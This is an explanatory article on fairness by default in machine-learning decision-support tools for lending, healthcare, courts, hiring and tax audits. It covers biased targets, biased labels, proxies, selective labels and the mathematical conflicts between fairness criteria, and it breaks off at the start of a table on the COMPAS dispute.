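# Fairness by default in machine learning tools that assist human decision makers

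## What decision-support tools do and what fair by default means

A decision-support tool is software that gives a score, a ranking or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Mortgage lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use such tools. Many use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Because the patterns come from the past, a tool can put some groups at a disadvantage even when nobody meant it to. A tool is fair by default if it meets a stated fairness criterion as delivered, without relying on its user to correct it.

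Having a person make the final decision does not ensure that it is fair. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025), a French-language introduction to the legal issues, gives the example of a bank employee who grants or refuses credit based on an AI system's assessment. It calls this a partly automated decision and describes the discrimination risks as largely similar to those of a fully automated one. The similarity depends on how closely the employee follows the assessment.

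### From past records to a decision

When a lender decides on a loan, it cannot observe whether the applicant will repay. Gradient Institute's *Fairness Demo*, an online teaching exercise, starts from this problem. The lender has to predict a risk score from things it can observe, such as the applicant's income and the size of the loan.

To build the predictor, a developer gathers records of past borrowers. Each record holds inputs (income, debts, payment history) and an outcome (repaid or defaulted). A learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes as well as possible. The trained model is in effect a long formula that takes a new applicant's inputs and returns a score, such as an estimated 72% chance of repayment.

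To turn the score into advice, someone must choose a threshold, the cut-off at which the tool starts to recommend approval. With a threshold of 70%, the applicant at 72% gets a recommendation and an applicant at 68% does not. A higher threshold keeps out more people who would default, but also more who would have repaid, so the choice depends on how the lender weighs a bad loan against a lost customer, which data cannot determine. When a tool only ranks people, its user still sets a threshold, as a recruiter does by reading only the first thirty names. Finally, the loan officer considers the recommendation along with the rest of the file and decides.

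American mortgage lending follows this chain closely. The most common tool is Desktop Underwriter, owned by Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. According to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-03, Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025), the software weighs the borrower's credit history and factors such as the down payment, savings and the ratio of debt to income. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes two outputs, one indicating whether the loan is low enough in risk to recommend and the other whether it is eligible for the loan programme. Neither output binds the lender, so a human underwriter may turn down a recommended loan because the applicant's income could not be verified, or approve a loan the software did not recommend because the applicant had a good explanation for an old credit problem.

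In hiring, the software company Workday sells one feature that compares a résumé with a job posting and another that measures how well an application fits the vacancy. The employer's recruiters see the results. These descriptions come from Workday's own court filings of November 2026, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The filings answer a lawsuit over race, sex, age and disability discrimination, in which the parties disagree about who made the hiring decisions. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports that the plaintiff alleges the software shut him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer could consider him. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

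Courts use a much simpler tool, the Public Safety Assessment, to estimate whether a person awaiting trial will miss a hearing or be arrested again. Its developers derived it from about 750,000 past cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from APPR, the project that helps courts to use it. APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that the tool adds up points for nine facts about age, the current charge and criminal history, and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6 and a flag for violence. Anyone can look up the points and redo the sum, which is not true of Desktop Underwriter. Each jurisdiction writes its own table linking the scores to conditions of release. The scores and table together produce a recommendation, as MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* describes, and the judge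 makes the decision.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports from a national survey that 71% of US hospitals used predictive models linked to their electronic patient records in 2024. Hospitals commonly use these models to identify patients at high risk after they leave hospital, so that staff can decide whom to follow up. A high risk score brings help in this setting but can bring restrictions in court, so anyone comparing groups first has to say which result counts as favourable.

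### Protected groups and two kinds of discrimination

A protected group is a group of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, that discrimination law forbids using as a reason to treat them unfavourably. US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as when a lender refuses a Black applicant but approves a White applicant with the same finances. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, such as when a lender screens applicants on something that correlates with race but has no bearing on whether they repay. A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it. For example, a postcode can be a proxy for race.

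The mortgage study by Bhutta and colleagues shows how much the two ideas can differ. It covered nearly nine million US applications from 2018 and 2019, in which lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. The underwriting software is not allowed to use race or proxies such as neighbourhood, but it recommended a smaller share of Black and Hispanic applicants than of White applicants. If lenders had followed every recommendation, the gap between Black and White denial rates would still have been about 9 percentage points.

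When the researchers then compared applicants with the same recommendation and similar credit scores, debts, down payments and incomes, the gap shrank to 2 points. They think even this overstates disparate treatment, because lenders consider some risk factors missing from the data, and Black applicants appear to be somewhat riskier on those. So the study provides fairly good evidence that unequal treatment of similar applicants explains little of the gap in denials. It provides much less evidence about disparate impact, since the researchers did not set out to test whether lenders are justified in using every factor they use. They also point out that the differences in credit scores and debt may result from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the job market.

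Removing race from a tool's inputs does not remove the difference in outcomes. Such a difference can arise even when the developer is not prejudiced. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) notes that discrimination can arise unintentionally when a system learns from records of biased human decisions.

### Why the default matters

A tool is fair by default only if the supplier states a fairness criterion and the tool meets it as delivered, at the threshold and settings the user receives. To state the criterion, the supplier must specify the rate that should be equal, the groups it compares, the people on whom it measured the result and the size of difference it tolerates. A supplier who says only "We tested for bias" has specified none of these. A tool that meets the criterion only after the customer has found a disparity and adjusted the scores is correctable,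 which is a weaker property.

The idea of moving this work upstream has a clear source in Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a 2019 article in the journal *Science*. They observed that people who apply machine learning are often experts in medicine or finance and not in statistics, and proposed shifting the burden of ensuring good behaviour from the user of an algorithm to its designer. Formally, the designer must produce a learning algorithm *a* that satisfies

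Pr( *g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where *D* is the training data, *a*(*D*) is the model that the algorithm returns, *g* measures the undesirable behaviour (scaled so that zero or less is acceptable) and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. Suppose a lender can accept a gap of 5 percentage points between two groups' approval rates. Then *g* is the size of the gap minus 5 points, and with δ at 0.05 the algorithm may return a model that breaks the limit at most 5% of the time.

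In one demonstration, they predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated the men's grades and underestimated the women's. With the constraint in place, the average errors for men and women stayed within 0.05 grade points of each other. The user of their method chooses *g*, but a loan officer using a finished product does not, so whoever built or configured the product must already have chosen it and written down the choice.

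Often the user could not do the work anyway. Fannie Mae publishes the factors that Desktop Underwriter considers but, as Bhutta and colleagues note, not the algorithm, so lenders cannot inspect the model they use in their decisions. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021) still makes lenders solely responsible for complying with the law.

Hospitals are in a similar position. Chang and colleagues found that, among hospitals using predictive models in 2024, 80% got at least some from the company that supplies their patient records system, and only 57% had checked all or most of their models for bias. These figures are self-reported, and about half of the hospitals surveyed replied. Hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to check models on local patients, according to research described in *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*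 (2025). Those hospitals also tended to be richer, so the ability to pay for testing may explain part of the difference.

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines what a buyer can do to make a prediction tool fairer with access only to its scores. It uses records of 168,550 students at a college in Ontario, Canada, where software predicts which new students will finish their programmes and advisers contact those who seem likely to fail. The researchers built a replica of the prediction model and, without using its inner workings, applied six published methods for correcting a model's outputs. The methods shifted the disparities without consistently reducing them.

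The model predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. One method, which changes borderline predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group, widened this gap from 16 points to nearly 21. The researchers had used a version that treated the smaller group as disadvantaged, and international students were the smaller group. When they identified disadvantage from the observed disparity instead, the gap narrowed. The failure therefore came more from a bad assumption than from the method itself, and a well-informed buyer might have avoided it. Another method brought the groups' rates close together but flagged about half of all students, when the advisers could handle somewhere between 8% and 25%.

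These results come from one college and a replica, so the exact figures would differ for a real vendor's product. The buyer would still be in much the same position, which is the stronger argument for good defaults.

A good default does not excuse the buyer from testing the tool. The vendor does not know the customer's population, and a tool that meets its fairness criterion on the vendor's test data may fail it on a particular bank's applicants. McConvey and colleagues stress that contracts keep colleges from seeing how the model works and vendors from seeing how advisers use the scores. The default also covers only the tool's recommendations. JDI's *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), a policy paper from Queen's University in Canada, warns that evaluating a model is not the same as evaluating the decision process around it. A loan officer who follows some recommendations and rejects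 others can make the final decisions more or less fair than the recommendations were.

### A lending example

Suppose a tool advises loan officers on 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, where the groups differ in some protected characteristic. An applicant is "qualified" if they would repay the loan, which is true of 600 people in group A and 400 in group B. A real lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, but this example assumes that we know. The tool recommends 480 people from group A who would repay and 120 who would default, and 240 people from group B who would repay and 60 who would default.

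| Rate | In plain words | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Of all applicants, the share who would repay | 600 of 1,000 = 60% | 400 of 1,000 = 40% |
| Selection rate | Of all applicants, the share whom the tool recommends | 600 of 1,000 = 60% | 300 of 1,000 = 30% |
| True positive rate | Of those who would repay, the share whom the tool recommends | 480 of 600 = 80% | 240 of 400 = 60% |
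| False positive rate | Of those who would default, the share whom the tool recommends | 120 of 400 = 30% | 60 of 600 = 10% |
| Precision | Of those whom the tool recommends, the share who would repay | 480 of 600 = 80% | 240 of 300 = 80% |

The base rate describes the applicants and does not depend on the tool. The other four rates describe the tool's recommendations before a loan officer acts on them. True positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the 480 or 240 recommended applicants who would repay. The true positive rate divides that number by the total number who would repay, and precision divides it by the total number the tool recommends.

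A loan officer mainly sees the tool's precision. In each group, four out of five recommended applicants will repay, so a recommendation is equally reliable for both groups. But an applicant's chance of being recommended depends on their group. Applicants who would repay have an 80% chance in group A and a 60% chance in group B, while applicants who would default are three times as likely to be recommended in group A as in group B. Overall accuracy does not reveal these differences because it is similar for both groups, with the tool judging 760 applicants correctly in group A and 780 in group B.

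The bank could cite the equal precision as proof that its tool is fair, but a rejected applicant from group B who would have repaid could dispute this by citing the true positive rates, and neither would have made an arithmetic error.

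## Checking the target, the data and the inputs for bias

The bank and the rejected applicant disagreed about which rate matters, but both assumed they knew who would repay. In practice, a developer has only records of past borrowers, which can be wrong or incomplete in ways that differ between groups. Before training, the developer can check for these problems by examining first what the model predicts, then how people recorded that outcome, whose outcomes are missing, which groups have few records, and which inputs reveal group membership.

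### What the model predicts

The target is the outcome a model learns to predict. Often no database contains what the user cares about, such as a patient's need for care, so the developer substitutes a recorded quantity that seems close to it. If the two are related differently in different groups, a model can predict the substitute very well and still put one group at a disadvantage.

The best-known case is the commercial software studied by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). US health systems used it to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and for those between the 55th and 97th, their own doctor decided. The software did not use race. Its target was the patient's medical costs, a reasonable choice because the programme was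 partly meant to save money and sicker people usually cost more.

The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital, so they could compare the scores with both cost and health. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs were similar, at $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of barriers to getting care and differences in how doctors treated them. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' health needs.

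The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
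| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the models were fairly similar at finding expensive or ill patients. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A new target that combined health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

Doctors' judgement corrected much less of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level had been chosen. This is fairly strong evidence for fixing the target before delivery rather than relying on the tool's users to correct the problem.

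Sometimes the developer can measure several targets well, and choosing between them is a matter of policy. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks tax returns to audit in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025). They used data on 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, and estimated race from names and neighbourhoods because the IRS does not record it. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-income workers. Selection in that group is largely automated, so this case concerns the choice of target and provides little evidence about human judgement.

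To find out why the gap arose, the researchers needed to know who had underpaid, including people the IRS would not normally audit, so they used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. They trained one model to predict overclaimed credits and another to predict all underreported tax, then used each to select 1.45% of all credit claimants.

| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
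|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The disparity reversed when the target changed. Black claimants were more likely to have claimed a child who did not meet the rules, which leads to large credit overclaims. The claimants who underreported the most tax were mainly hiding business income and were disproportionately not Black. The IRS keeps its algorithm confidential, so the researchers could not test it with a different target. But according to public documents, its main programme for these audits looks for ineligible credit claims, and the simulated version produced a similar disparity.

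Changing this target would raise the share of audits involving substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Auditing a return with such income costs about $370, compared with about $23 for other returns from credit claimants. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the additional tax found would exceed the additional cost, though the IRS might have to do fewer audits at first.

A developer can run a similar test by training the same model on two or three defensible targets and comparing who ranks highest under each. The developer can also compare groups among people with equal scores, using a measure of the real goal, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions. Fixing a biased target means changing it, which requires knowledge of medicine or tax but no special fairness algorithm.

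### How people recorded the outcome

Even a well-chosen target can be biased if people record it differently for different groups. Suppose a bank has records of 100 past borrowers from each of two groups, all with the same income and debts, and 80 in each group repaid. Group A's branch records a default when a payment is 90 days late, but Group B's branch does so after 30 days, so 20 of Group B's 80 repayers appear in the records as defaulters.

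A model that can tell the groups apart predicts an 80% chance of repayment for group A and 60% for group B. With a threshold of 70%, it recommends everyone in group A and nobody in group B, although both groups repay equally often. Checking the scores against the records would not reveal the mistake, because the recorded repayment rates are also 80% and 60%.

Criminal records have a similar problem. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) points out that police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases US crime data against Black people. A court tool that predicts arrest is therefore partly predicting police activity.

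Ceccon and colleagues also measured how much damage wrong records do. They took seven datasets, changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones in the training data, and tested the resulting models on unaltered records. In a dataset on income, changing 20% of these outcomes widened the gap between men's and women's true positive rates from 8 to 21 percentage points. In a set of chest X-rays, the gap grew from 1 point to 9. The effect was much smaller in some datasets, including one on employment, where the gap stayed at 5 points. The experiment treats the original records as correct, which they may not be, but it isolates the effect of the added errors.

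The most reliable test is to check a sample of records against a better measurement. The bank could apply one definition of default to the payment histories from both branches. Without a better measurement, a developer can look for indirect signs. Ceccon and colleagues compare how well a model ranks recorded successes above recorded failures in each group. Worse ranking in one group suggests faulty records, although the inputs could also be less informative for that group. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) describes a way to find the training records that contributed most to a model's mistakes, so that a person can recheck those records first. The paper tests this method on handwritten digits and X-rays with deliberately altered labels, so how well it works on loan files is still unknown.

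The best fix is to correct the records. If that is impossible, the developer can look for an outcome to predict that depends less on human judgement, or reweight the data. Reweighting requires an estimate of how many records are wrong.

### Whose outcomes are missing

A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from. According to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024), the problem also occurs in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing.

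In the lending example with 1,000 applicants per group, suppose loan officers follow every recommendation. The bank lends to 600 people in group A and 300 in group B, and 80% of the borrowers in each group repay. The bank never learns that 120 of the people it turned away in group A, and 160 in group B, would also have repaid. If it calculates true positive rates from the outcomes it knows, it gets 480 out of 480 and 240 out of 240, or 100% for both groups. The real rates are 80% and 60%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap in true positive rates among approved applicants is zero whatever the tool does.

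One repair is to estimate the missing outcomes. Lenders call this reject inference, and *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes it as popular in credit. The estimates bring errors of their own, and Valdrighi and colleagues derive how these distort a measured gap. For the gap in base rates,

measured gap = true gap + (*r*<sub>A</sub>*ε*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>*ε*<sub>B</sub>)

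where *r* is the share of a group that the bank rejects and *ε* is the average amount by which it overestimates repayment among those people. In the example, the bank rejects 40% of group A and 70% of group B. Suppose it underestimates repayment by 10 points in both groups. The base rate then comes out 4 points too low for group A and 7 points too low for group B, so a true gap of 20 points looks like 23. Equal errors do more harm to the group that the bank rejects more often.

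Assuming that every rejected applicant would have defaulted is worse. The base rates would then appear to be 48% and 24% instead of the true 60% and 40%. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) warn against this assumption because it especially harms groups that lenders have excluded in the past.

A bank can also give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble rejected applicants. This works badly when the bank has few such borrowers, because those few then determine the result. Loan officers who approve people against the tool's advice supply some of the missing outcomes, but they presumably choose applicants who look promising for reasons outside the data.

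The most direct test is to approve a small random sample of applicants below the threshold and see who repays. The random tax audits did the equivalent for the IRS. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, lending more often where predictions were uncertain improved fairness measures without reducing the lender's returns. They also describe a legal risk: two similar applicants may get different answers by chance, and an applicant whom the model expects to repay may be refused. A bank can avoid such refusals by randomising only approvals below the threshold. Similar applicants may still get different answers, and the extra defaults still cost money.

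Missing outcomes also create feedback, in which past decisions shape the data for the next model. A bank that wrongly approves someone finds out when that person defaults. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) points out that a bank usually doesn't find out when it wrongly rejects someone, so retraining does not correct the mistake. A refusal can also leave applicants without the money they need to improve their finances, according to *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026). They would then look worse the next time they apply. To detect feedback, a bank can record which model and which officer influenced each decision, then compare outcomes from the random sample with the current model's predictions. Adding the sample's outcomes to the next training set also corrects the feedback.

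### Which groups have few records

If a bank has rarely lent to a group, it has few records of that group. A model trained to minimise its average error may then predict poorly for the group, because it has few cases to learn from and errors on those cases barely change the average. Lee and colleagues note that this can make members of the group look riskier than they are.

The developer can start by comparing each group's share of the training data with its share of the people the tool will assess. The developer should then measure the model's errors separately for each group, because a low share does not always lead to unfair results. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the disadvantaged group from the training data entirely, the gap in true positive rates changed significantly in only three of eight comparisons, growing in two and shrinking in one. They conclude that researchers have overemphasised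 under-representation. Their conclusion is probably right where the inputs predict the outcome in the same way for everyone, but where they don't, records from one group are a poor substitute for records from another.

The usual fix is to collect more data, but the quality of the records matters. When 20% of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes were wrongly recorded, leaving the group out of training produced a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. Five of those six differences were smaller than their standard deviations, so this is weak evidence for leaving anyone out, but it is a good reason to check new records before adding them.

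Small groups also make the test less reliable. In a German credit dataset where 19% of people were 25 or younger, the gap between age groups averaged 7 points over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 13. A developer who ran the test once could have found a large gap or none. So the test data needs enough people from each group, even when the model would perform adequately without them in the training data.

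### Which inputs act as proxies

In the two-branch example, deleting the group column would not help, because the model could use the branch as a proxy for the group and learn the same scores of 80% and 60%.

To test for proxies, a developer can train a second model to predict the protected characteristic from the remaining inputs. Ceccon and colleagues score this model by the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.93 for sex in the income data and nearly 1 for sex in the chest X-rays. It scored only 0.68 for ethnicity in the employment data, which helps to explain why wrong records had so little effect there. The employment model could not easily distinguish the groups from the inputs, so it spread the errors over both. If the bank's model could not distinguish the two groups of borrowers at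 all, it would likewise give everyone the average score of 70%.

Removing strong proxies, the inputs most closely related to the protected characteristic, can limit the damage from biased records. In the experiments, wrong records had less effect as the researchers removed these inputs. But many proxies carry useful information. Court tools typically use age, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine* correlates with race in US criminal data because Black defendants tend to be younger. Removing age would reduce a tool's indirect information about race, but could also make its predictions worse.

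Deleting a protected characteristic can create bias when the same input predicts different outcomes for different groups. Suppose that among people with a certain criminal record, 30% of men and 20% of women reoffend, and the data contain equal numbers of each. A model that ignores sex predicts 25% for all of them, which overstates the women's risk and understates the men's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that treating women like men can overstate their risk of reoffending.

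An input can also be less complete for one group. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether taxpayers may claim a child, and Elzayn and colleagues found that the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers were much more likely to lack information about the father. This may partly explain why prediction widened the disparity. Selecting returns by their actual credit overclaims would have produced a gap of 1.08 percentage points between Black and other claimants, while selecting them by predicted overclaims produced a gap of 1.75 points.

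A developer can find inputs that are less reliable for some groups by comparing missing values and prediction errors across groups. The developer may be able to fix the problem with a better source of information, such as another record of who a child's parents are, or, if the law permits, with a model that treats the input differently for each group.

### Faults that later constraints cannot repair

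A fairness constraint is a condition the developer imposes on a model, such as equal true positive rates. Most of these conditions depend on the recorded outcome, so errors in the record affect them. In the lending example, suppose 400 people in group B would repay, but the records wrongly list 100 of them as defaulters. The table shows what the developer would measure if the errors fell at random, and if they fell only on people the tool did not recommend.

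| Rate for group B | True value | Errors at random | Errors only among people not recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 17% | 9% |
| Precision | 80% | 60% | 80% |

When the errors are random, the true positive rate stays correct because the repayers who are still recorded as such are a representative sample of all repayers. Liao and Naghizadeh prove more generally that when records miss qualified members of the disadvantaged group at random, a tool trained to have equal selection rates or equal true positive rates still has them in reality. This does not hold for equal false positive rates.

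But errors are not always random. In the last column, group B's true positive rate appears to be 80%, the same as group A's, so the tool would pass a test for equal true positive rates even though the real gap is still 20 points. Trying to close a measured gap can also make things worse. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) identifies this danger in medical and other images. In a lending simulation with biased repayment records, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that every constraint relying on those records failed.

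Comparing selection rates does not require the recorded outcome, so errors in that outcome cannot hide a gap in the rates between groups. But equalizing the rates does not correct a bad target. If the hospital software had selected equal shares of Black and White patients but still predicted cost, it would have filled each group's places with the patients likely to cost the most, who were not always the sickest.

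## Choosing a fairness criterion

Comparing selection rates is only one way to test a tool, and in the lending example precision and true positive rates led to opposite conclusions. The tool's supplier has to choose between such measures, partly because it is mathematically impossible for a realistic tool to satisfy all of them when base rates differ.

### Five criteria for groups

A group criterion requires some rate to be equal across groups. In the formulas below, *R* = 1 means the tool recommends the applicant, *Y* = 1 means the applicant would repay, *S* is the score, and the vertical bar means "among".

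| Criterion | Formula | Lending example (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Pr(*R*=1 ∣ A) = Pr(*R*=1 ∣ B) | 60%, 30%: fails |
| Equal opportunity | Pr(*R*=1 ∣ *Y*=1, A) = Pr(*R*=1 ∣ *Y*=1, B) | 80%, 60%: fails |
| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, and Pr(*R*=1 ∣ *Y*=0, A) = Pr(*R*=1 ∣ *Y*=0, B) | 80%, 60% and 30%, 10%: fails |
| Equal precision | Pr(*Y*=1 ∣ *R*=1, A) = Pr(*Y*=1 ∣ *R*=1, B) | 80%, 80%: passes |
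| Calibration within groups | Pr(*Y*=1 ∣ *S*=*s*, A) = Pr(*Y*=1 ∣ *S*=*s*, B) for every score *s* | Depends on the scores |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity because they considered demographic parity seriously flawed. A bank could meet demographic parity by approving creditworthy applicants from group A and carelessly chosen applicants from group B, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity would also rule out a perfect predictor if it recommended 60% of group A and 40% of group B. A perfect predictor meets both equalised odds and equal opportunity.

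The recommendations alone do not show whether the tool is calibrated. Suppose it gives only three scores and recommends everyone who scores above 70%.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 600 | 480 | 300 | 240 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 600 | 120 |

These scores are calibrated, so a loan officer can read a score of 40% the same way for everyone. An officer who sees only "recommended" or "not recommended" cannot read those labels the same way for both groups. Among the people the tool does not recommend, 30% in group A would repay, compared with 23% in group B.

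Calibration alone does little to prevent discrimination. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores applicants on their postcode and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and White applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. Similarly, the bank in the lending example could give all 1,000 members of group B their group's average score of 40%. The scores would still be calibrated, but the tool would recommend nobody from group B.

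### Criteria for individuals

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define it with the condition

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *d* measures how different applicants *x* and *y* are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 to 1, and *D* measures how much their chances of each result differ. If *d* is 0.1, their chances of a recommendation may differ by at most 10 percentage points. A fixed threshold usually breaks this rule, because an applicant just above it is certain of a recommendation and one just below it is certain not to get one.

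Choosing *d* is the hard part. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of two job applicants who each have a year's experience, one with a bachelor's degree and one with a master's. An employer would have to put a number on that difference and every other one like it. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or civil rights organisation to propose the measure and the public to debate it.

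A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017) illustrates this with a car insurer. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars then overcharges that group, even though it never uses ethnicity.

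To test for this, the insurer needs a causal model, a set of equations describing how group membership affects everything else about a person. Nobody can observe the same driver with a different ethnicity, so the data cannot fully confirm the model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the analyst must first choose which imaginary worlds to compare with the real one. Two careful analysts could therefore disagree about whether the same tool is fair. Group criteria are easier to test because a developer can use records of scores and outcomes to estimate how closely a tool meets them.

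### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict follows from the definitions of the rates. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The tool recommends TPR × *pN* qualified people, where TPR is the true positive rate. If its precision is PPV (short for positive predictive value), it recommends (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people for each qualified one. Dividing the number of unqualified people it recommends by all (1 − *p*)*N* unqualified people gives the false positive rate, FPR:

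FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to prove that a tool with equal precision cannot also have equal true positive and false positive rates when base rates differ. Suppose the bank keeps precision at 80% and raises group B's true positive rate to 80%, the same as group A's. The false positive rates must then be

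Group A: (0.6/0.4) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 30%

Group B: (0.4/0.6) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 13.3%

The bank can equalise any two of the three rates by letting the other differ, as these examples show.

| Rates held equal | True positive rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Precision (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and true positive rate | 80%, 80% | 30%, 13.3% | 80%, 80% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 26.7%, 60% | 10%, 10% | 80%, 80% |
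| True and false positive rates | 80%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 80%, 64% |

Equalising precision and false positive rates is especially harmful here, because the tool would have to reject nearly three quarters of group A's creditworthy applicants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

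- The scores are calibrated within groups, in the strict sense that 40% of the people with a score of 40% are qualified.
- Qualified people have the same average score in each group.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in each group.

They showed that a tool can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. To see why, note that calibrated scores in a group add up to the number of people who would repay. Let *x* be the average score of defaulters and *y* the average score of repayers, each the same in both groups. Dividing each group's total by 1,000 gives

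Group A: 0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0.6

Group B: 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.4

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every defaulter scores 0% and every repayer scores 100%. The three-score tool instead gives repayers an average score of 71% in group A and 58% in group B, and defaulters an average of 44% in group A and 28% in group B.

If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. One is to give everyone the same score, so a tool can meet all three conditions and still be useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their result also applies to human judgement, so a loan officer who scores applicants by hand faces the same limits.

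Demographic parity has a conflict of its own. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, their selection rates differ by

(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) × (TPR − FPR)

A tool that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies demographic parity only if the groups' base rates are equal or the tool recommends unqualified people as often as qualified ones. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) therefore recommends comparing base rates before relying on demographic parity.

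### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, software from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Larson, Mattu and colleagues tested it for the news organisation ProPublica in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). They obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial, and checked which defendants were arrested for a new crime within two years. They counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk.

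| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
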